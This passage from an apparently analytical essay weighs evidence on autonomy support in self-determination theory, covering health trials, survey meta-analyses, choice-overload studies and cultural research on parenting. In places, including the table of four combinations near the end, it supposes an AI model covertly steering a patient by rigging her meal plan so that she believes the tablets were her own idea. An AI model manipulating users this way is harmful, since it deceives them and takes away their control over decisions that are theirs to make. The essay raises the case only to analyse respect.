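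On average, the programme group received 7.4 more supportive techniques than the comparison group. In a single conversation, a counsellor might offer choices, give reasons, express confidence, help with planning and show warmth. The number of extra techniques made no difference to how well a programme worked, and studies that offered choices did no better than studies that didn't. Programmes in which someone expressed confidence that the participant could succeed had larger effects on behaviour at follow-up, which looks like support for competence. But programmes that helped people make plans or solve problems had smaller effects on psychological health. Ntoumanis and colleagues suggest that such help may feel controlling if it comes before a person wants to change.

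Studies that rewarded progress saw larger rises in autonomous motivation, although one would expect the reverse from the early puzzle experiments. Ntoumanis and colleagues made a very large number of these comparisons without correcting for the resulting false positives, and they regard them all as a source of hypotheses.

Two studies from 2026 found a larger role for autonomy. Georgescu, Gigout and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous motivation and adherence intention in long-term breast cancer treatment*, surveyed 412 women in France, nearly all of whom were taking tablets for breast cancer. Many women stop such treatment early because of its side effects. Women who felt more autonomous had much more autonomous motivation, which strongly predicted whether they intended to continue treatment (a coefficient of 0.69). Controlled motivation did not predict this intention (0.02). Competence also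 played a part here, as the strongest predictor of autonomy.

Verrastro, Saladino and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-Supportive Healthcare, Medication Adherence, and Life Satisfaction in Adolescents with Epilepsy*, surveyed 1,219 Italian teenagers. Those who found their doctors more supportive tended to report taking their medication more reliably and being more satisfied with their lives. Both correlations were 0.36, so differences in perceived support account statistically for about 13 percent of the variation in each.

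Neither study was a trial, and each measured everything with questionnaires at a single time. Georgescu and colleagues also chose the order of the three needs in their model because no other order fitted the data well. So the two studies extend the old associations to new groups of patients, but don't show whether supportive doctors cause the benefits. A randomized trial now under way may help answer that question for smokers. According to its protocol, *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)*, it tests motivational messages designed around the three needs and chosen by a machine-learning system. But it uses a scale of perceived competence to measure the theory's part in any benefit, so it is unlikely to settle how much autonomy contributes.

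### What the comparison groups received

The first premise of the convergence claim compares autonomy support with controlling guidance, but most of these trials did not. The smokers in the comparison group had community care, and the back patients had ordinary physiotherapists, whom patients rated almost as highly as the trained ones. Ntoumanis and colleagues calculated effect sizes by comparing the group in each study that received the most supportive techniques with the group that received the fewest, which may have been left alone rather than controlled.

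Comparing supportive programmes with ordinary care could make autonomy support look better or worse than it is. Lonsdale and colleagues cite research in which physiotherapists and other practitioners often took a controlling approach. If ordinary care is already somewhat supportive and somewhat controlling, the difference between a fully supportive doctor and a thoroughly controlling one should be bigger than the difference the trials found. On the other hand, people in a supportive programme often get more attention and practical help than people in ordinary care, and a controlling programme with the same extras might also produce better results than ordinary care.

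Researchers rarely run the direct comparison because it would be unethical to assign patients to a doctor who punishes or abuses them, but they can test milder pressure. Patrick and Williams describe an earlier trial in which 316 smokers discussed their smoking with a physician, who used one of two styles, chosen at random for each patient. In one, he asked for the patient's view, acknowledged it, and gave reasons for his advice. In the other, he dominated the conversation, left the patient little choice, and told the patient what to do without explaining why. Both styles followed the same standard steps for helping people quit.

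This is close to the comparison the premise needs. The researchers checked who was still smoking after 6, 12 and 30 months, a long time for one conversation to have an effect. Patrick and Williams report that the physician's style, as raters judged it from the recordings, predicted smoking indirectly. That is weaker evidence than a direct finding that more patients quit after the supportive conversation. The trial also measured smoking, so it doesn't show which conversation would leave a patient happier.

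A more informative trial would have three groups, all with the same information, access to medication and amount of contact. One group would have a supportive adviser, another a controlling one, and the third an adviser who only gave the facts. Researchers would track everyone's wellbeing for a year or two, whether or not they did what their adviser hoped.

That last condition matters because many of the trials count doing what the adviser hoped as success. Ntoumanis and colleagues accept that supporting people's autonomy includes letting them keep smoking or refuse a recommended medicine, and that medical ethics allows for such decisions. But a patient who has thought it over and refused can get the same adherence score as one who keeps forgetting. If the woman with diabetes listens to her doctor's reasons, asks good questions and decides to try the diet without the tablets, her doctor may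 have fully supported her autonomy, yet her decision would count against him in a trial of medication adherence.

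## Whether autonomy support causes the wellbeing that goes with it

Outside health care, most research on autonomy support consists of surveys. Pupils rate their teachers, employees rate their managers, and the same people report how they feel and how well they are doing. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) pooled correlations from 881 samples, with 443,556 people in schools, workplaces, sport, families and clinics. *Need Support and Need Thwarting* (Howard et al., 2024) did the same for 388,912 students in 637 samples. The table gives the average correlation between autonomy support and each outcome.

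| Outcome | All settings | Students only |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Negative mood | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Life satisfaction (for students, also a sense of meaning) | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| General performance | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Grades, test scores and similar measures | 0.20 | 0.11 |

These associations with wellbeing are strong compared with the average correlation in psychology, which Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022) put at about 0.21 in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, a review of 60 meta-analyses on the theory. They conclude that the evidence strongly supports the theory's relevance to work, health care, parenting and education. In *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom*, Patzak and Zhang (2025) pooled 94 classroom studies and found that students with more supportive teachers were also more motivated and engaged.

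The columns of the table agree partly because they share data. Slemp co-wrote both reviews, and Howard et al. took many of their studies from the same literature search. The correlations also vary a lot around the averages. Howard et al. estimate that four-fifths of the true correlations between autonomy support and students' general wellbeing lie between 0.19 and 0.57.

The first premise of the convergence claim is true only if autonomy support causes the wellbeing, and most of these studies can't show that it does. Howard et al. classify 73 percent of their samples as surveys taken at a single time and only 5 percent as experiments. If something else produces the correlation in each sample, pooling hundreds of samples will give a very precise estimate of the correlation without showing how much autonomy support affects wellbeing.

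### When one person does all the rating

A student who is having a good week may rate her teacher as more understanding and her life as more satisfying, even if the teacher has done nothing unusual. Suppose a person's general outlook correlates at *a* with her ratings of support and at *b* with her ratings of wellbeing, and nothing else connects the two. Her ratings will then correlate with each other at

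$$r = a \times b$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, their product is 0.25, which is more than half of the 0.42 correlation for life satisfaction. To produce the full 0.42, outlook would have to correlate at about 0.65 with both ratings. A good week is unlikely to produce correlations that high, though a lasting cheerful temperament might come closer.

Performance offers a way to check this, because other people can judge it. Slemp and colleagues found that autonomy support correlated at 0.28 with performance when people rated their own, but about a third less when someone else, such as a teacher or supervisor, rated it (0.18) or when it was measured objectively (0.20). If the correlation with life satisfaction shrank in proportion, it would fall from 0.42 to just under 0.3. That is only a guess, because life satisfaction has no objective measure to compare against, but it suggests that having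 the same person rate both things accounts for some of the association and not all of it.

Ratings of support can depend on who gives them. Most of the classroom studies relied on students' reports, and only nine used observers. Patzak and Zhang describe a 2021 study in which autonomy support predicted students' engagement when students filled in the questionnaires, but teachers' reports gave the opposite result. In the Dublin physiotherapy trial, experts heard a large difference between trained and untrained physiotherapists, but patients barely noticed it.

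A defender of the theory can say that questionnaires are right to measure the patient's impressions because, according to Ryan and colleagues, a deadline or a reward affects motivation through what it means to the person. This defence is reasonable, but it is less help to an adviser, who can't choose how the patient will interpret his actions.

### Questions that overlap

Some of the correlations are high partly because the questionnaires ask similar things. A patient who agrees that her doctor gave her "choices and options" will probably also agree that she feels "a sense of choice and freedom". Slemp and colleagues found that autonomy support correlated at 0.57 with feeling autonomous, more strongly than with any wellbeing measure. In health care, the correlation with feeling autonomous was only 0.23, though it came from 11 samples.

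The definitions of autonomy support and need satisfaction also overlap. Patzak and Zhang found eight studies that defined autonomy support partly as providing learning activities in ways that satisfy students' needs. Under that definition, a teacher whose pupils' needs go unmet can't count as fully supportive, so some association between support and need satisfaction is guaranteed. Researchers also disagree about whether setting tasks of the right difficulty and giving reasons count as autonomy support or structure.

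Slemp and colleagues found about 60 different measures of autonomy support, and results can depend heavily on which one a study uses. In classrooms, autonomy support correlated with intrinsic motivation at 0.57 in studies that used one family of questionnaires and at 0.17 in studies that used another. The lower figure comes from only five samples, but it is hard to say how strong the relationship is when the correlation depends this much on the questionnaire's wording.

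Overlap between the questions is less of a problem for the correlation between autonomy support and life satisfaction. "My teacher listens to my ideas" and "I am satisfied with my life" have little in common, so a link between them must have some other explanation.

### Happier people may get kinder treatment

Autonomy support and wellbeing may go together because people who are already doing well get more support. A teacher can easily offer choices to a cheerful pupil who works hard, but may give orders to a sullen one who hasn't done the reading. Slemp and colleagues say they could not rule this out and treated support as the cause on theoretical grounds.

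Data on students' personalities fit this explanation. Howard et al. found that students who reported more autonomy support were more conscientious (0.27), agreeable (0.23) and extraverted (0.17), and less neurotic (−0.17). Teachers may give such students more support, or such students may rate their teachers more favorably. Support might also shape personality, but a teacher who has a student for one year seems unlikely to change it much.

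A third factor could also produce both the support and the wellbeing. Parents whose own psychological needs were better satisfied gave their children more autonomy support (0.37). Secure jobs and enough sleep, for example, may make a family's parents patient and its children contented, and the children might be nearly as contented if the same parents were slightly more controlling.

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by following people over time and comparing each person with herself. Suppose Anna usually scores 80 on a wellbeing scale and rates her teacher's support at 6 out of 7, while Ben usually scores 60 and rates the same teacher at 4. Comparing Anna with Ben gives a positive correlation even if nothing the teacher does affects either of them. In a within-person analysis, researchers check whether Anna scores above 80 in the month after she rates the teacher at 7, and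 whether her rating of the teacher rises after a month in which she was happier than usual. If her wellbeing follows changes in support and not the other way around, the case for a causal effect is much stronger.

This removes the influence of Anna's temperament and upbringing, because they are the same every month. It doesn't remove the influence of things that change, such as a new friendship that makes her happier and easier to teach.

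The large reviews can't settle this in the same way, because they pooled ordinary correlations, which mix differences between Anna and Ben with changes in Anna. Leaving time between the two questionnaires doesn't help, because if Anna is more cheerful than Ben in September, she probably still is in June. More than 70 percent of the studies Slemp and colleagues included measured everything at once, and according to their review, few of the others used designs and statistical models suited to detecting causal effects.

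Slemp and colleagues found that some correlations were weaker when more time passed between measurements. The correlation between autonomy support and feeling autonomous fell by about 0.014 per month, or roughly 0.17 over a year if the decline were steady. They take such declines as a sign that passing influences, such as the mood of the day, may inflate correlations in surveys that measure everything on one occasion. However, a real effect that wears off would produce the same pattern. They also did not test whether the correlations with wellbeing itself declined.

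### Warmth, competence and the absence of pressure

Supportive advisers tend to be supportive in several ways. Of the specific behaviours Howard et al. compared with autonomy support, warmth correlated most strongly with it (0.57). Slemp and colleagues found that autonomy support correlated at 0.68 with relatedness support, which covers warmth, care and interest in the person. Relatedness support also correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.50) than autonomy support did (0.42).

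These figures allow a rough estimate of how much autonomy support adds if relatedness support stays the same:

$$\beta = \frac{0.42 - (0.50 \times 0.68)}{1 - 0.68^2} \approx 0.15$$

So if two students have equally warm teachers, but one teacher is a standard deviation more supportive of autonomy, we would expect that teacher's student to be only about 0.15 standard deviations more satisfied with life. The same calculation gives a coefficient of about 0.40 for relatedness support. The 0.50 comes from only six samples, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but warmth could plausibly explain most of the association between autonomy support and life satisfaction.

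In a related analysis, Howard et al. divided up the variation in students' positive emotions that several kinds of teacher and parent behaviour together explained. Relatedness support accounted for 36 percent of this explained variation, controlling behaviour for 27 percent, competence support for 20 percent and autonomy support for 13 percent. For negative emotions, controlling behaviour accounted for 55 percent and autonomy support for 9 percent.

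The result for warmth need not be a problem for self-determination theory, since relatedness is one of its three basic needs and taking someone's perspective is also a way of caring about them. But the claim that welfare and respect converge needs more than evidence that kindness helps, because a warm adviser can still make other people's decisions for them. A devoted father may choose his daughter's course and flat, for example, and she may be happy with both.

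The result for controlling behaviour fits the convergence claim better, since it suggests that pressure makes people feel worse. But teachers can avoid controlling behaviour without supporting autonomy. The two kinds of behaviour correlated at only −0.27, so many teachers do a fair amount of both or little of either. If the benefit comes mainly from not feeling pressured, an AI assistant that cares only about wellbeing has little reason to prefer the autonomy-supportive reply to the literal one or the covertly steering one, since neither of those would make the woman with diabetes feel pressured.

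### Missing studies and interested reviewers

Publication bias seems a smaller problem for the surveys than it was for the health trials. Slemp and colleagues tested for it in several ways. Correcting for bias would change 90 percent of their averages by no more than a fifth, according to the summary of those tests that they trust most. A stricter summary put 41 percent of the averages in doubt, though some of these looked too low rather than too high. Howard and colleagues found signs of bias in 32 of 175 estimates.

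Unpublished studies can still change a conclusion. Ryan and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of feedback in which 15 published studies found that negative feedback increased people's interest in a task compared with neutral feedback or none, while 30 unpublished studies found that it reduced their interest. The theory predicts that positive feedback is better for interest than negative feedback, and the unpublished studies found a larger effect in that direction than the published ones. If researchers had been hiding results that contradicted the theory, one would expect the unpublished studies to have found a smaller effect.

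Some of the reviewers have a stake in the answer. Richard Ryan, who co-founded the theory, also co-wrote the review of 881 samples and led the review of 60 meta-analyses. Ryan and colleagues searched their own files and the theory's website before turning to the usual databases, and they did not register a plan in advance. But two people screened the articles independently, and the team published the extracted results and a list of the articles rejected at the last stage, so critics can check their choices.

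The dispute about rewards shows how much such choices can matter. Three meta-analyses between 1988 and 1995, none by the theory's founders, found that rewards could undermine interest. But Cameron and Pierce found no meaningful effect in their own 1994 meta-analysis and recommended abandoning that part of the theory.

Howard et al. got similar results without either founder's involvement, so the correlations with wellbeing don't seem to depend on who pools the studies. The founders' influence may matter more for how people interpret the correlations, though other researchers also read them as causal. Patzak and Zhang, for example, write that autonomy support and structure "elevated" students' motivation, though most of the studies they drew on used questionnaires.

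### One message in 89 countries

An experiment avoids many of these problems because the researcher decides who gets the supportive treatment. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) describes one of the largest in self-determination research. Between April and September 2020, researchers randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read a supportive message about social distancing, a controlling message, or no message.

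Both messages explained what social distancing was and why it mattered. The supportive one also acknowledged how hard it was to change one's daily life, gave reasons, and emphasised choice within the limits of the situation. The controlling one used shame and pressure, with words like "should" and "must". This comparison is much closer to the one in the first premise than a trial against ordinary care is, although the researchers measured motivation and plans instead of wellbeing.

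The table compares average scores after the two messages. Most of the scales run from 1 to 7. A partial *r* is a correlation that adjusts for other variables in the analysis. Here, a positive one means the supportive message led to higher scores.

| Outcome | Supportive | Controlling | Partial *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defiance (such as wanting to do the opposite) | 2.54 | 2.79 | −0.064 |
| Autonomous motivation | 6.09 | 6.01 | 0.034 |
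| Controlled motivation | 4.58 | 4.68 | −0.026 |
| Intention to keep distance next week | 5.56 | 5.54 | 0.009 |
| Weeks they meant to avoid places and activities (0 to 24) | 17.37 | 17.61 | −0.010 |

With so many participants, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. The researchers therefore decided in advance to disregard any effect whose confidence interval included partial *r* values smaller than 0.025 in magnitude. Of the differences in the table, only the one in defiance met this standard.

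People rated the controlling message as more controlling, by 4.15 to 3.46 on a seven-point scale, a *d* of about 0.4. Across everyone in the study, feeling controlled correlated with defiance at 0.52. If that correlation were entirely causal, an increase of 0.4 standard deviations in feeling controlled should raise defiance by 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.21 standard deviations. The actual difference in defiance was about 0.16 standard deviations, roughly three-quarters of that prediction. This is good evidence that a pressuring tone provokes some resistance, even if the amount is small.

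The results for intentions look worse for the theory at first. People with more autonomous motivation had much firmer intentions to keep their distance (a partial *r* of 0.43), yet the supportive message did not change intentions. But it hardly changed autonomous motivation either. Even if motivation caused intentions to the full extent of the correlation, we would expect the message to have an effect on intentions of only

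$$0.034 \times 0.43 \approx 0.015$$

The confidence interval for the actual effect ran from 0.001 to 0.021, which includes this figure. The experiment therefore leaves open whether autonomous motivation leads people to act. But it does show that a health ministry can't use a strong correlation between motivation and intentions to predict what it will gain by rewriting a leaflet. People may value social distancing because they are old or live with someone who is ill, and those facts would also give them firm intentions, whatever the leaflet's tone.

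The researchers give several reasons to think the test was weak. The message took about two minutes to read, and by then participants had probably seen hundreds of others about the same thing. Their autonomous motivation already averaged about 6 out of 7, which left little room to raise it. A sympathetic message also doesn't help someone who has to go out to earn a living.

A smaller group of 1,981 people took part within a month of their country's first restrictions, when the subject was newer. In this group, the supportive message had larger effects on autonomous motivation (0.117) and defiance (−0.217). Its effect on intentions for the next week was 0.038 and not statistically significant, but the calculation above gives an expected effect of only about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group this size. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

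I don't think the lack of room explains everything. On average, participants intended to avoid places such as restaurants and gyms for about 17 of the next 24 weeks. They could have added several more weeks, but the supportive message did not persuade them to.

Longer programmes are a fairer test of what a supportive adviser can do. In the health trials that Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled, the programmes raised perceived support by 0.64 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.42 between support and life satisfaction were entirely causal, and psychological health responded in the same way, that increase should improve psychological health by 0.64 × 0.42, or about 0.27 standard deviations. The measured improvement was 0.29 when the programmes ended.

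The match is closer than anyone should expect from such different studies, so the trials give no reason to dismiss the correlation as an illusion. But the trials had weak blinding and combined several techniques, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from supporting autonomy.

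## When more choice does not help, and whether culture matters

Offering choice is the autonomy-support technique that looks most like respect, and psychologists have often tested it by itself. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled 41 of these studies in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*. In one of the pooled studies, a well-known experiment from 1978, some participants chose three of six puzzles, while experimenters assigned three to the others. Those who chose spent more of a later free period on the puzzles.

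Having a choice raised intrinsic motivation by an average *d* of 0.30 or 0.36, depending on the statistical model. When Patall and colleagues adjusted for unpublished studies that were probably missing, the estimate fell to between 0.21 and 0.24. With an effect of 0.22, someone who had a choice would be more motivated than someone who didn't in about 56 of 100 random pairs. Choice improved effort and performance by similar amounts. The review did not pool any effects on wellbeing.

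Part of the benefit of choice may come from getting what one wants, whoever decides. In a 1977 experiment, the choice group ranked five tasks and got their favourite, while the other group did not get a preferred task. The difference in motivation was very large (0.91), but giving people their favourite task without asking them might have produced some of it. The effect of choice was also larger when the comparison group faced the most controlling treatment, so some of the difference may reflect the harm of being denied a choice.

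Choice can also backfire. Patall and colleagues describe a study in which students who set their own pace spent less time studying and did worse than students whose pace the experimenter set.

Self-determination theorists expect choices to help most when they let people act on their own values and interests. Yet Patall and colleagues found the largest effects for choices unrelated to the substance of the task, such as the fantasy details in a children's maths game. Perhaps small choices give people a sense of freedom without the effort of a hard decision.

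This result is awkward for the convergence claim, because respect matters most for large decisions, such as whether the woman with diabetes takes tablets at all. A doctor who only wanted to motivate her might let her choose the time of day and the colour of the pillbox without telling her that she could refuse the tablets. But laboratory tasks rarely involve important decisions, so the result may not apply to medicine.

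### Six jams or twenty-four

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment that seemed to show that more choice can be worse. They set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24, and gave everyone who came over a coupon for a dollar off. More shoppers approached the larger display, but 30 percent of those who saw 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 percent of those who saw 24.

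Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed the process more but found it harder and more frustrating, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3). When offered a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part, 48 percent of the people who had chosen from 6 accepted it, compared with 12 percent of those who had chosen from 30.

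These results have been hard to repeat. In his dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, Benjamin Scheibehenne reports three attempts to replicate earlier findings, with 850 people in total. None of the attempts found an effect. One repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original.

In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They coded the effects so that a positive *d* meant choice overload, in which a larger set of options made people less satisfied or less likely to choose. The average effect was 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Published experiments were more likely to find overload than unpublished ones, and older experiments were more likely to find it than newer ones.

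An average of zero doesn't mean that the number of options never matters. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimate that the true effects vary between studies with a variance of 0.12. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them should lie in the range

$$0.02 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{0.12} \approx -0.66 \text{ to } 0.70$$

A longer list might therefore help people considerably in one setting and harm them just as much in another. But a few extreme studies produced much of this variation in effects, which shrank a great deal when Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results.

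People who know what they want seem to do better with more options. In a 2003 experiment, people who had an ideal chocolate in mind were more committed to their pick after choosing from 16 than from 4, while people without an ideal were less committed after choosing from the larger set. How complex the options are may matter too. In another experiment, people were less satisfied after choosing from 30 pencils than from 6 when the descriptions covered six attributes (*d* = 0.81), but not when they covered only one.

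Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and tried to identify the conditions in which overload appears. They found it more likely when:

- the options are complex;
- the decision is difficult, for example because time is short;
- people are unsure what they prefer;
- people want to decide with as little effort as possible.

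Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect was statistically significant. This result is compatible with the earlier meta-analysis, although they present it as a contradiction. If long lists hurt people in hard, unfamiliar decisions and help them in easy, familiar ones, the average could easily be near zero. There is still some reason for caution about the conditions, because Scheibehenne ran six further laboratory experiments to find out when overload occurs and ruled out most of the explanations he tested.

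A doctor may reasonably worry about overloading a newly diagnosed patient, who often faces complex options without settled preferences. But the small sets in Scheibehenne's meta-analysis averaged seven options and the large ones 34, while a doctor may have only three or four treatments to discuss. The experiments also compare having many options with having few, never with having no choice. At most they give the doctor a reason to shorten the list. Shortening it can still bypass the patient's choice if he leaves out a treatment she would have wanted and doesn't tell her that others exist.

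Self-determination theorists can accept all this, because people can act willingly without having 24 jams to choose from. They gave a similar answer to psychologists who argued that making choices tires people out and leaves them with less self-control. Patall and colleagues describe experiments from 2006 in which Moller, Deci and Ryan compared free choices with choices where they subtly pressed people towards one option. The free choices improved persistence and performance, and only the pressured ones were tiring. Other researchers have since had trouble reproducing this kind of fatigue, so the theory may not have needed defending against it.

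### When a mother chooses

A year before the jam study, Iyengar and Lepper published a more serious challenge, a study in which some children did best when they had no choice. White American and Asian American children worked on word puzzles. Some chose which puzzles to do, some were told that the experimenter had chosen for them, and some were told that their mothers had.

Patall and colleagues calculated the effect sizes below. A positive *d* means that children who chose for themselves did better than children for whom someone else had supposedly chosen.

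| Children | Outcome | Own choice against experimenter's | Own choice against mother's |
|---|---|---|---|
| White American | Free time spent on puzzles | 2.58 | 2.74 |
| White American | Performance | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| Asian American | Free time spent on puzzles | 1.15 | −1.06 |
| Asian American | Performance | 0.91 | −1.15 |

White American children did much better when they chose for themselves than when they thought the experimenter or their mothers had chosen. Asian American children also did better with their own choice than with the experimenter's, but they did best when they thought their mothers had chosen. Averaged over both comparisons, choosing for themselves made almost no difference to how well the Asian American children did.

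The mothers had not chosen anything. Iyengar and Lepper gave each child in the other two groups the same puzzles that a child in the first group had picked. The Asian American children therefore did well because they believed that their mothers had decided, not because their mothers knew what they liked.

In a second experiment, children played a maths game in which either they or other people chose a few trivial details. Asian American children enjoyed the game more and learned more from it when their classmates had supposedly chosen than when they chose for themselves. Classmates have no authority over a child, so obedience to parents can't be the whole explanation, and a sense of belonging may matter more.

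The sizes of these effects are hard to believe. A *d* of 2.74 implies that a child who chose for herself would beat a child whose mother chose in about 97 of every 100 random pairs. Patall and colleagues treated several of the 1999 results as outliers and reduced them before averaging. The comparison between Asian American children's own choices and their mothers' involved only 34 children. A rough 95 percent interval for the −1.06 runs from −1.8 to −0.3, so the direction is fairly secure but the size is uncertain.

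Self-determination theorists reply that these children may have been acting autonomously. A child who trusts her mother and feels close to her can internalize the mother's choice and do the puzzles as willingly as if she had picked them herself. A stranger's choice is harder to internalize. This reply fits the view of some philosophers that autonomy means endorsing one's motives.

The reply fits the pattern in the table, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a child does badly when someone else chooses, the theorist can say that the choice felt controlling, and if she does well, that she endorsed it. To test this, researchers would need to measure how willingly the children acted, separately from how well they did. Patall and colleagues list only free time and performance as outcomes for the puzzle experiment, and neither settles whether the children felt free.

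In 2003 Chirkov and colleagues measured willingness more directly in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*. They asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they would follow various cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. In all four countries, people whose reasons were more autonomous reported greater wellbeing. People also seemed to find hierarchical practices harder to make their own than egalitarian ones. The theory can therefore allow for willing deference to elders, though it may also predict that people follow egalitarian practices willingly more often.

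This was a survey, so happier people may have described their reasons more favourably. It supports the claim that acting willingly goes with wellbeing in quite different societies. It does not settle whether people are better off making their own decisions, because someone can endorse an arrangement that others made for her.

### Parents in 53 countries

Four countries are too few to show much about culture in general, but two recent meta-analyses of parenting cover many more. Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting*, pooled data on 126,423 people. Parents' autonomy support correlated with children's wellbeing at 0.30, and psychological control correlated with ill-being at 0.26. When they held psychological control constant, the correlation between autonomy support and wellbeing fell only slightly, to 0.26, so lower pressure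 from supportive parents does not fully explain why their children are happier. The associations held across world regions and regardless of how individualistic or hierarchical a country was.

Pinquart and Nguyen (2026), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support*, pooled 404 studies of 266,627 young people in 53 countries. They looked at psychological and behavioural problems instead of wellbeing, so a negative correlation means that more autonomy support goes with fewer problems. They also distinguished promoting volition from promoting independence. Promoting volition means encouraging a child to make choices that reflect her own values and interests, with or without her parents' help. Promoting independence means encouraging her to think, decide and solve problems without them.

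| What parents promoted | Correlation with anxiety, depression and similar problems | Correlation with aggression and delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind of autonomy | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Volition | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Independence | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Differences between countries accounted for 8 percent of the variation in the results for anxiety and depression, and differences between ten world regions accounted for none. Differences between studies within the same country accounted for about 70 percent. A doctor who knew only where a patient's family came from would therefore know little about how much the patient would benefit from support for her autonomy.

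Culture did matter in one respect. Pinquart and Nguyen used an index of power distance, which is how far people in a country accept unequal power, for example between parents and children. Promoting volition was associated with fewer emotional problems about as strongly in hierarchical countries as elsewhere, but the association for promoting independence was weaker there. They estimated that a 40-point increase on the roughly 100-point index would bring the correlation for independence about 0.13 closer to zero, enough to cancel an average correlation of −0.13. Plausible values for this change range from 0.02 to 0.24, and they found no significant effect of power distance on the correlations for aggression and delinquency.

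The two reviews broadly agree, which makes it unlikely that supportive parenting is linked to wellbeing only in the West. Individual studies are less consistent. Pinquart and Nguyen cite one in which parents offering independent choice was related to better outcomes for American adolescents but not for Ghanaian ones. In another, promoting volition was related to fewer depressive symptoms among Russian adolescents but not among American ones, the reverse of what we would expect if autonomy mattered more in individualistic Western cultures.

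There is less evidence on independence than the number of studies suggests. In the least individualistic countries, nearly 85 percent of the results concerned volition, so the researchers had little chance of finding out if independence was less helpful there. Parents who promote volition also tend to promote independence, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.70 in earlier studies. The results are also correlational and often based entirely on children's own reports.

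### Willing acceptance and the right to decide

Separating autonomy from choosing reconciles the theory with the jam study and with the findings on children whose mothers chose for them. But it weakens the argument for letting people decide. If a child can satisfy her need for autonomy by happily accepting her mother's choice, then evidence that this need matters doesn't show that she has to make the choice herself. The parenting studies also weaken that argument, since promoting independence was less strongly associated with fewer problems than promoting volition was. But they don't show that deciding is unimportant, because promoting volition also involves encouraging children to make choices.

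Suppose the sister of the woman with diabetes talks to the doctor, and they choose the tablets. The woman trusts her sister and takes them gladly. She might give the same answers on the theory's questionnaires as a woman who had weighed the options and chosen the tablets herself. For respect, it matters whether she asked her sister to decide. If she did, handing over the decision was her own choice. Otherwise, her sister and the doctor made a decision that was hers to make, even though she is content with the result. The children in the 1999 experiment hadn't asked their mothers to choose either, but mothers may decide many things for young children that nobody may decide for a competent adult.

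A defender of convergence has a good practical answer. Both groups of children did better when they chose for themselves than when the experimenter chose for them, and a doctor who has met a patient twice is much more like the experimenter than like the patient's mother. Someone who wants the patient to act willingly usually can't count on her adopting his choice, so his best course is to let her choose.

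This gives most advisers a reason to leave decisions to the people they advise, but the reason gets weaker as trust grows. After twenty years, a family doctor may know that his patient will happily accept whatever he picks. If he cares only about her wellbeing, he has less reason to ask her. Respect still requires him to ask, unless she has told him she would rather he decided.

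## Feeling autonomous and being in control

In self-determination theory, a patient who gladly accepts whatever her doctor picks is autonomous, even though he makes the decision. Ryan and Deci define autonomy as regulation by the self in their 2006 review, *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy*. A person acts autonomously if she endorses what she is doing, even when someone else demanded it, so she can be autonomous without being independent.

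Drivers in the United States have to stop when a school bus lets children off. One driver stops because he wants the children to cross safely, and another only because he fears a fine. Both are following the same law, but on Ryan and Deci's account only the first acts autonomously.

Ryan and Deci draw on several philosophers. Paul Ricoeur held that people can consent to things they did not choose. For Harry Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, so a smoker who hates his craving does not smoke freely in this sense. Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. But he added a condition called procedural independence, which requires that nobody produced the person's acceptance by deception, hypnosis or similar means.

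Arvanitis and Kalliris (2023), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Autonomy in Self-Determination Theory*, argue that the theory's idea of autonomy agrees with philosophical accounts like these, mostly those that include freedom from interference as well as the ability to direct one's own life. If they are right, the theory's concept of autonomy involves more than an experience. But most of the evidence about wellbeing comes from questionnaires, which record only the experience.

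### Four combinations

Felt autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does. Actual control means that one's own decision determines what happens. The woman with diabetes could have both, neither, or one without the other.

| | She has actual control | She lacks actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels autonomous** | She hears the case for and against the tablets and decides to try the diet first. Her doctor accepts this. | The AI assistant rigs the meal plan so that she gives up on the diet. She thinks the tablets were her own idea. |
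| **She does not feel autonomous** | Her doctor would accept either answer, but she takes the tablets because she feels she would be a bad mother if she refused. | Her husband stands over her every morning until she swallows the tablet. |

The steered woman has some control, since she fills the prescription herself, but the assistant picked the outcome and arranged her information so that she would arrive at it. Control comes in degrees, and a pre-ticked box usually takes away less of it than a lie does. In the seventeenth century, John Locke described a purer case of feeling autonomous without being in control. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes up and happily stays, though he could not leave.

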